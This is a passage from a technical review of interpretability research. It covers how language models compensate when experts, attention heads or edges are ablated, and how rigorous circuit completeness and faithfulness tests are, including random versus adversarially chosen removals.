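Removing one expert from layer 15 did about as much damage as removing seven from layer 9. An increase in loss of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%, and an increase of 0.431 nats lowers it by about 35%.

An average over layers would hide this difference. With seven experts removed, the average rise across the six tested layers is 0.117 nats, and layer 15 accounts for 62% of the total rise. If the ten untested layers behaved like the five early ones in the table, the average over the whole model would be about 0.077 nats, less than the rise for layer 9 alone. Removing experts at random from the whole model would also take few from layer 15. Finding a fragile layer therefore requires plotting a separate curve for each layer.

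Averaging over tokens also hides large differences between them. Removing seven experts from layer 15 raised the loss by a median of less than 0.02 nats, but the 95th percentile was 2.63 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to about one fourteenth of its original value. At the other tested layers, the 95th percentile was at most 0.71 nats, which cuts the probability roughly in half. Layer 15 is therefore a bottleneck for a minority of tokens, and the model predicts most tokens about as well with one active expert there as with eight.

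The evidence that early layers tolerate removals within a single layer is fairly convincing. Removing seven of eight active experts leaves only eight choices of which one to keep, so a cleverer adversary could do little more damage. However, Engmann and colleagues removed experts from only one layer at a time, and small losses in several layers might add up or interact.

Their main experiment tested whether common statistics can identify the important experts. For OLMoE and two other mixture-of-experts models, they ranked experts by how often the router chose them, by their average routing weight, and by the size and variability of their activations. At each of 200 token positions, they compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked active experts. None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. Targeted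 removal based on these statistics would probably do no more damage than random removal.

The router's weight for the specific token did better, but only in layer 15 of OLMoE, where removing the highest-weighted expert did more damage than removing the lowest-weighted one (p = 0.0013). Even this result is doubtful, since a second, rank-based test gave p = 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. Engmann and colleagues had dismissed a similar result in another model because the two tests disagreed.

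They do not settle on a cause for layer 15's fragility. Removing an expert there changes the residual stream about 41 times as much as removing one from layer 0. But the changes grow with depth almost as steeply in one of the other models, and routing weight did not predict damage in that model's last layer. Layer 15 is also OLMoE's last layer, so no later layers can compensate for the damage, as they often do in other experiments. This could explain part of the difference.

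### The Hydra effect

A component can raise a token's score directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Its direct effect includes only the first of these. Its total effect is the change in the score when we ablate it and let later components run normally. We might expect a useful component's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation also deprives later components of its output.

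McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that a layer's total effect was usually smaller than its direct effect. They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated whole attention layers or MLP blocks at the last position by substituting outputs from 15 other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

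"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two kinds of compensation for ablation. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, made attention layer 20 add more to the answer's score, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The other kind involved late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred token. When an ablation reduced that score, these blocks lowered it less.

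In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, attention layers and MLP blocks together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2 points would seem to contribute only 0.6 when ablated alone. Attention layers provided more of the compensation after early layers were ablated, while MLP blocks provided nearly all of it after layer 23 was ablated.

McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to separate two cases in which ablating a component leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the output is y = x + f, where x is the component's contribution and f is the contribution of everything later. In the first case, f always equals −x, so the later components cancel x and y is 0 whether or not x is present. In the second, f is 0 while x is intact and takes x's usual value when x is missing, so y stays at that value. The network has a backup only in the second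 case.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows this kind of compensation, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it may still encourage it. McGrath and colleagues offer a more speculative explanation, that training occasionally breaks components and so favors networks that still work without them.

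### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating an entire attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on general text, using up to a million tokens for the smaller models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

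For each head, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several families of models. On average, it rarely restored the full loss. It was close to zero for some tokens, and for others it more than replaced the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Removing a component can therefore do serious harm on particular prompts even when its average effect is small.

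Self-repair appeared even for heads in the last layer, where no later head or MLP block could respond. The cause was LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its overall size before the model computes its scores. If S is this factor in the intact model and S′ is the factor after ablation, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

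Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablation then changes the score by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the scaling factor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, which makes S′ smaller than S. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, this happened on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

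Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, after limiting each token's figure to between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere they give 30% as LayerNorm's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of the direct effect, for example, and LayerNorm restored 30%, LayerNorm's share of self-repair would be half. They treat the figure as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

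Much of the remaining self-repair can come from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed. If a head adds 1 to a score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 MLP neurons per layer, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined.

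The neurons involved in self-repair change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out. An adversary might prevent much of the repair on a single prompt by removing a few neurons along with the head, but no small fixed set of neurons is likely to have the same effect across varied prompts.

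### Copies, backups and rescaling

Ablating a single component can leave the behaviour unchanged for at least three reasons. Another component may already do the same job in the intact model, a backup may become active only after the ablation, or normalization may enlarge the remaining scores. Removing both the component and its suspected replacement doesn't distinguish the first two, because the behaviour fails in either case.

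Freezing the later parts of the model distinguishes them. Rushing and Nanda used this method to isolate the effect of LayerNorm. The experimenter ablates the same component in three runs. In the first, all later components keep their outputs from the intact model, and LayerNorm's scaling factor stays fixed. In the second, only the scaling factor can change. In the third, everything runs normally.

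| Cause of the flat result | Everything later frozen | Only the scaling factor free | Everything free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy active all along | Score falls, but the answer survives | Same fall | Same fall |
| Backup that responds to damage | Large fall | Large fall | Small fall |
| Rescaling | Large fall | Small fall | Small fall |

Real cases can combine these causes. If the score falls by 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 in the three runs, rescaling has restored 0.3 and later components have restored another 0.3. The experimenter can check what the responding component did in the intact model. If it was lowering the score, at least part of the apparent repair comes from it lowering the score less after the ablation. If it contributed little before the ablation and a lot afterwards, it is a backup. The three-run test works for components that affect the output directly, but ablating a component that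 acts entirely through later ones would not lower the score in the fully frozen run.

The final scaling factor multiplies every token's score by the same amount, apart from any constant offset. It can make a fall in the correct token's score look smaller, but it cannot restore that token to first place. A removal curve based on accuracy therefore avoids nearly all of this artefact.

Another way to tell a constant correction from a backup is to gradually reduce a component's output. A constant correction should shrink in proportion to that output, while a backup that responds only to serious damage should stay inactive until the component is nearly off. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on whole layers. It compared the directions of outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point the same way and −1 for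 outputs that point in opposite directions.

In five of the seven model families studied, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other during ordinary processing, with an average similarity of about −0.2. As a layer's contribution was scaled from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly, as we would expect from a constant correction. Ablating the earlier layer would then also remove the correction, so the model would lose less than the layer's direct effect suggests.

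When the contribution was set to zero, however, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in the early layers. Removing a correction would not produce this on its own, so there may also be a backup. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme settings put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that the response may be unrelated to the ordinary correction.

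They found no such opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, so constant correction of this kind is unlikely to explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

### Looking for a replacement circuit

An experimenter can also remove an entire circuit and search the damaged model for another one that does the same job. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this for its animacy task and found no strong, compact replacement, which is evidence against a small, dedicated backup. The study also found that ablating just 20 edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1, and a strong backup should have kept it higher. The search could not rule out a weak replacement spread over many edges. It might also have missed a replacement made of several copies if it scored edges one at a time.

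## Testing published circuits with random and chosen removals

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for indirect object identification by removing heads from it, both at random and with a greedy search. Random removal suggested that the circuit was complete, but the greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit behave very differently from the full model. Later studies have compared circuits with random sets of components on more tasks and models.

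### The indirect object circuit

In this task, a sentence introduces two people, repeats one of their names and should end with the other. Wang and colleagues built test sentences from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Function |
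|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next one |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect the repeated name and signal where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by another route |
| Subject inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of that name |
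| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names, so the average carried no information about which name occurs twice.

"Interpretability in the Wild" found the backup heads by ablating all three name movers at once, which lowered the logit difference by only 5%. It then measured which heads now affected the output directly, and kept the eight with an effect above 2% that had no other role in the circuit. Four of these already resembled name movers in the intact model. Copying by the backup heads explained only part of this self-repair. The negative name movers also pushed less against the right answer, and one of them began to support it.

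When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, its 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference (3.10 out of 3.56). A circuit can pass this test even if it omits a backup head, so they also tested for completeness.

### Random and greedy tests of completeness

Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. Completeness requires the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

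to be small for every subset K of the circuit's heads. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same loss. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads, and ran a greedy search for subsets with a large gap.

Every random subset and every class gave a small gap, but the greedy search found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes. One consisted of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Wang and colleagues could not explain what the worst subsets had in common.

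The sizes of the random subsets may explain part of the difference. If every subset is equally likely, a draw removes 13 of the 26 heads on average, and removes seven or fewer only 1.4% of the time. The greedy subsets that Wang and colleagues list contain four to seven heads. Removing half of the circuit may damage both the circuit and the model so badly that their performance can't differ much. Random subsets of four to seven heads would have been a fairer comparison.

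Random removal was still useful for comparing two circuits. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers and some of the less clear-cut heads. With everything else ablated, its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 lower. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the full model did much better than the circuit after losing the same heads. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so adding the other 13 heads fixed the failures that random removal could detect but not the worst ones.

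An even larger gap may exist, because the published procedure does not maximize the gap directly. At each step, it draws ten of the remaining heads at random and removes the one that changes the circuit's own score the most. It does not use the model's score to choose, although Wang and colleagues describe the search as maximizing the gap between the two scores.

To show that each head contributes something, Wang and colleagues run the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, and list its score after removing small sets of heads. These scores also give a rough adversarial curve for the circuit. The table gives the lowest score listed for each number of heads removed. Head 4.11 means head 11 in layer 4.

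| Heads removed | Lowest score listed | Which heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.62 | None |
| 1 | 1.75 | Previous token head 4.11 |
| 2 | 1.05 | Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.43 | Three of the four subject inhibition heads |
| 4 | 0.24 | All four subject inhibition heads |

The intact circuit scores 2.62 in this table and 3.10 in the earlier test, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Removing two heads cuts the score by more than half, and removing three leaves 16% of it. Nobody chose these sets to do the most damage, so the true adversarial curve may be lower. The full model may withstand the same removals better, because heads outside the circuit can compensate for the removed ones.

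### Inputs that the average hides

The completeness gap is the difference between two averages over many sentences. If removing K leaves the circuit 2 points above the model on half of the sentences and 2 points below it on the other half, the gap is zero. A circuit could therefore pass the test for every K even if it disagrees with the model on every sentence.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found such disagreements by searching for the sentences where they were worst. Their search shows where the explanation fails, but it does not measure how many heads can be removed before the behaviour is lost.

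Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design difficult inputs for the model itself. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day". The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Removal curves measured on the original templates may not hold for sentences like these, where the intact model already has a much smaller logit difference.

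### Necessity and damage to other tasks

Li and Subramani tested circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They ranked components with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching). A task's circuit contained every component that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They used 200 other prompts to measure the effects of ablation.

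A score of 0.5 on their necessity measure means that the drop in accuracy from ablating the circuit exceeds the drop from ablating a matched random set by half of the model's original accuracy. They also measured the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is ablated, averaged over the other five tasks. The table gives averages over all tasks and models, first under zero ablation and then under mean ablation.

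| Circuit | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap in percentage points, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Ablating the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks did clearly more damage than ablating random sets, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. For these larger components, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

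The circuits share many components, which explains the low specificity. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also split pairs of circuits into shared and exclusive parts. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition, where ablating the exclusive part did more damage. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

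The random control may also make circuits look more necessary than they are. It is meant to match the circuit's mix of attention heads and MLP blocks, but some circuits leave too few blocks outside them for that. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks, and its addition circuit for a single prompt contains 23.7 of them on average. That leaves about two for the control, which must then either use attention heads in place of the other blocks or be smaller than the circuit. Much of the measured necessity could therefore come from the model's general need for its MLP blocks. The RelP circuits in the same model are between 19% and 61% MLP blocks, depending on the task, and their average necessity is 0.11, compared with 0.47 for the EAP-IG circuits. This gap is consistent with that explanation, though the two sets of circuits may differ in other ways too.

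Ablating the circuit for an unrelated task is therefore a useful second control. It shows whether the chosen components matter specifically for this behaviour or keep the whole model working, like the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found.

Circuits made of neurons were more specific but much less consistent across prompts. On average, the neurons in a task's circuit made up only about 4% of the top-ranked neurons for a given prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP blocks. A fixed set can therefore miss what a particular prompt depends on. For indirect object identification, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same for learned features in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the 256 features shared across prompts left accuracy at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own highest-ranked features, the log probability of the correct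 name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search can return different circuits for the same behaviour, but these are not necessarily backups for one another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers made separate datasets from rarer and more common tokens and ran the extraction three times for each.

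They used a method called ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and deletes any whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. If two connections back each other up, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. A small change in the data can change which one it deletes, so two runs can return different circuits, neither of which contains both connections.

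The 75 circuits differed in their edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In the four models larger than 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared across most of the datasets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation. They also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference, which makes it less likely that the method simply missed a difference between the circuits.

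In the larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while equally large sets of EAP-IG's highest-ranked edges recovered only 2% to 15%, so circuit size alone does not explain ACDC's scores. Random sets of the same size would give another baseline for the shared core, and they would probably do even worse because their edges are chosen without regard to importance.

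The number of circuits a search returns is a poor guide to how many removals an adversary needs. Suppose three runs return the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, e}. Each is sufficient, but removing a breaks all three. If the runs had returned {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}, an adversary would have needed at least three removals. The number needed depends on the minimum hitting set, the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every circuit. A large shared core is a reason to suspect that this set is small. The direct test is to remove all or part of the core from the intact model and see whether the behaviour survives.

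Even this example assumes that the edge lists are exact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can provide routes missing from the published circuit, so a circuit tested this way may seem to withstand removals that would break it if only the listed edges were kept.

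### Circuits small enough to test completely

Senthil Kumar trains a model to use a smaller circuit, which can then be tested more thoroughly. In each round, the procedure ranks the remaining edges, cuts up to 30% of them and trains a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) to reproduce the original model's output through the edges that are left. It keeps the cut only if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries a smaller cut.

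The experiment covered four tasks, eight models and three random seeds, and produced circuits of 3 to 1,976 edges. Senthil Kumar then removed each circuit from the network and compared this with removing the same number of random edges. The table gives median accuracies.

| Task | Intact | Circuit removed | Random edges removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
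| Agreement between subject and verb | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Completing Python docstrings | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

In three of the four tasks, accuracy falls well below chance when the circuit is removed, because each removed edge carries an activation from a prompt with a different correct answer. In the agreement task, for example, the activation comes from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number, which pushes the model towards the wrong verb. Accuracy therefore drops both because the model loses correct information and because it receives misleading information. An ablation that only removed information might leave accuracy closer to chance.

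The random removals take out as many edges as the circuit contains, but they don't match its edges by layer or type. How strict a test they provide depends on the circuit's size. The induction circuit in Gemma 3 1B has 3 of the network's 3,537 edges. Three random edges have about a 0.25% chance of including any of them, so random removal would look harmless even if all three were indispensable. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 has 453 edges, 22% of the network's total, so removing that many at random should do some damage. On the agreement task as a whole, it lowered performance by 12 percentage points.

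In a stricter control, Senthil Kumar replaced every edge from a circuit head to the final output with an edge from another head in the same layer. Median accuracy fell by 62 percentage points, and 30 of 32 circuits did no better than chance. Adding a random edge had no effect. The result therefore depends on the particular heads, not just their layers.

### Single edges, pairs and all subsets

Removing a whole circuit doesn't show which of its edges are necessary. Senthil Kumar switched off one edge at a time and counted the edges whose loss lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. The median share of such edges was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task, but 100% in circuits with at most eight edges. In the largest docstring circuit, no single edge reached the threshold, although removing a whole circuit for that task typically brought accuracy to zero. The single-edge tests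 used 96 prompts, so an edge counted only if removing it added about five or more wrong answers.

Many edges that seem unimportant alone must matter in combination. Senthil Kumar removed pairs of edges in 48 circuits, using 169,476 ablations, and compared the damage from removing each pair with the sum of the damage from removing each edge alone. Every circuit had at least one pair for which these differed, and an edge had a median of 7.4 such partners. Removing two edges that back each other up does more damage than the sum, but removing two that are both necessary for the same step does less, as with neurons 277 and 617 in the fly simulation. A difference alone therefore does not show that two edges are backups.

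Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in each of the 19 circuits with 13 or fewer edges. In 11 circuits, no smaller subset kept accuracy within 5 percentage points of the full model. Seven others could lose between one and three edges and stay within that limit, and the last needed only 3 of its 12 edges. The smallest adequate subsets had between three and nine edges.

If a circuit has no smaller adequate subset, removing any one edge pushes its accuracy below the threshold. Its worst-case tolerance when run alone is therefore zero, and removing a random edge breaks it just as reliably as removing one chosen by an adversary. This fragility results from pruning, which deletes backups along with everything else the circuit can do without, so it is no evidence that the original model was fragile.

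The training also changed the model. Before training, a circuit of comparable accuracy for indirect object identification in GPT-2 contained 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues described. After training, it contained 24 heads, including 17 of the 26. Senthil Kumar also altered the signal from the subject inhibition heads and checked whether the answer changed as the published account predicts. It did in 93% of cases in the trained circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model, which presumably has other routes that counteract the change.

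There is good evidence that the trained and original models are related. On the median run, the trained circuit chose the same answer as the original model 96.5% of the time, and nearly all its edges were among those EAP-IG had ranked highly before training. But agreement on undamaged prompts does not show how the original model responds when edges are removed. The accuracies of 0.00 in the table show that the trained models have no adequate backup for induction or docstrings outside their circuits. Finding out whether the original models had one would require removing the same edges from them.

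### What a win over random sets establishes

Shi and colleagues tried to make such comparisons more formal in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which Li and Subramani credit with statistical tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite that paper and the study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso as finding that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

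The simplest test ranks a circuit against random sets of the same size by how much damage ablating each one does. If the circuit were just another random set, it would have a 1% chance of doing more damage than all 99 others in a test. An experimenter who gets this result can conclude that the circuit contains something more important than a typical set does. But this random control is so loose that a badly wrong circuit can pass and a correct one can fail.

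Suppose the behaviour of the invented model with 144 heads depends on the chain of three necessary heads, and a proposed circuit contains one of those heads and 13 irrelevant ones. Removing the circuit always destroys the behaviour, while removing 14 random heads from the other 130 destroys it about 20% of the time. The circuit easily passes this comparison, although 13 of its 14 heads are irrelevant and it omits two necessary ones.

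Now suppose the behaviour depends on the three copies, and the proposed circuit contains two of them. Removing the circuit has no effect because the third copy remains, so the circuit looks no more important than a random set even though both heads contribute. In the quorum, every set of 14 heads is equally harmless to remove, so no circuit of that size could look more important than a random one, although all 144 heads contribute.

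The random sets also don't help bound the worst-case tolerance. In the chain example, the damage from removing the 14 chosen heads is enough to show that the tolerance is at most 13, and restoring those heads one at a time would show that it is zero.

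## Adversarial ablation of everything outside the circuit

The standard test of faithfulness, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* states in terms of edges, removes everything outside the circuit at once. A circuit can pass this test because the effects of the omitted components cancel out.

### How omitted components cancel

Suppose a circuit adds 3 to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one. Outside the circuit, component A adds 4 and component B subtracts 4.

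| Removed from the complement | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A only | −1 |
| B only | 7 |

Removing the whole complement changes nothing, so the circuit looks faithful, but removing A alone makes the model prefer the wrong answer. The usual test of necessity would also fail to reveal that the circuit omits A and B, because removing the circuit and keeping A and B lowers the logit difference to 0, just as it would if the circuit were complete.

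Averaging the logit difference over random subsets hides the omission, because the four subsets in the table average 3, the same as the intact model. Averaging the size of the change reveals it. Random subsets change the logit difference by 2 on average, while an adversary who removes only A or only B changes it by 4.

When the cancellation involves many components, random subsets can miss the worst damage. Suppose ten components outside the circuit add 0.4 each and ten others subtract 0.4 each. An adversary who removes the ten helpful ones lowers the logit difference to −1, as before. If an experimenter removes each of the 20 with a probability of one half, the wrong answer has the higher logit in only about one draw in 5,000. A thousand draws have an 18% chance of including such a failure.

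Many methods search for a small set of components that performs well when everything else is ablated. This makes such cancellation more likely than it would be by chance, because the search can omit an important component without lowering performance if another omission offsets it.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a search of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

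For each task, they trained a mask that turned each node on or off. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Training minimized a combination of task loss and circuit size, with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average activation over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

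At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of similar overall ability. The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits from otherwise intact models, which severely impaired performance. They concluded that the circuits were sufficient and necessary.

Neither result rules out cancellation, since the circuit in the example with A and B passes both tests. The evidence for sufficiency also comes from removing everything outside the circuit at once, the same condition the search optimized for. A prediction about new inputs gives more independent support. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from open brackets over the whole context, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer context would dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on longer lists, but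 dense models of similar ability had the same weakness, so it may not be specific to this circuit.

### A replication that found unfaithful circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. As before, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori also found several signs that the full models did not work in the same way as their circuits.

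One check ran pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the real task, a phrase like "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the nonsense answer. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. But the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning probably built this circuit from nodes that normally do other things.

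A circuit for the real pronoun task left out an important step. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of the nodes that compute this attention pattern, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because the only nodes it kept for carrying information through the head responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The full model could not have relied on this shortcut, because it had many other nodes carrying information through the same head.

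Individual nodes also changed roles after pruning. In a circuit for a simplified version of indirect object identification, one node was negative on female names, but in the full model it was positive on male names. Another node in the circuits for this task registered the gender of the first name and adjusted the score of "him" accordingly, but in the full model its final activation did not depend on the first name. A third, from a circuit that chose between a full stop and a question mark, distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

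The clearest evidence comes from prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers. The simplified task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences about two people of opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both people have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 for opposite genders and 0.81 for the same gender, so it must have been using mostly the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a low loss. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so they had only the second rule.

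Normalization may have helped the small circuits pass. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm enlarges what is left. If many nodes each contribute a little to the right answer, a circuit with only a few of them can still give that answer a high score. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. On prompts with matching genders, fixing the factors improved the circuits from a larger model but worsened those from a smaller one, so normalization explains only part of the problem.

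These results do not apply directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that using averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori criticizes only the pruning method and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

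One commenter on the post, apparently from Gao's team, praised the work and found the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very clear, but was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, since "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The main question remains open because nobody has reported running all of Drori's checks on the original circuits with mean ablation.

### Letting an adversary choose the removals

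In another comment on Drori's post, a developer of a method called parameter decomposition proposed a harder test. The researcher first chooses which nodes to keep. An adversary then uses gradient ascent on masks to choose which of the other nodes to ablate, making the loss as high as possible. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever nodes the adversary chooses.

This test would make the shortcut in the pronoun circuit harder to use. The adversary could remove the nodes that direct the head's attention to the name but leave the other information-carrying nodes in place. The head would then collect information from every word in the sentence, which would probably disrupt the answer. To prevent this, the circuit would have to include the nodes that direct attention.

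According to the same comment, the test also removes the need to freeze the LayerNorm factors. This makes sense because the adversary can leave most of the complement in place, which keeps the residual stream at roughly its usual size. A circuit that works only when LayerNorm enlarges its output would then fail.

### Splitting weights into removable pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use an adversary to find the components themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices, called rank-one subcomponents:

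W ≈ Σ U꜀V꜀ᵀ

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction, V꜀, and writes a proportional amount in another direction, U꜀. An extra term, Δ, makes up the difference between W and the sum of the pieces. The pieces need not follow the boundaries between neurons or attention heads.

The importance of a piece of a matrix depends on the input. For example, suppose a matrix doubles the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second unchanged, with one piece handling each coordinate. Removing the second piece makes no difference on the input (3, 0), because that piece outputs zero anyway, but it changes the output on (3, 5).

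A second neural network predicts each piece's causal importance g at every token position, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The method then multiplies the piece by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

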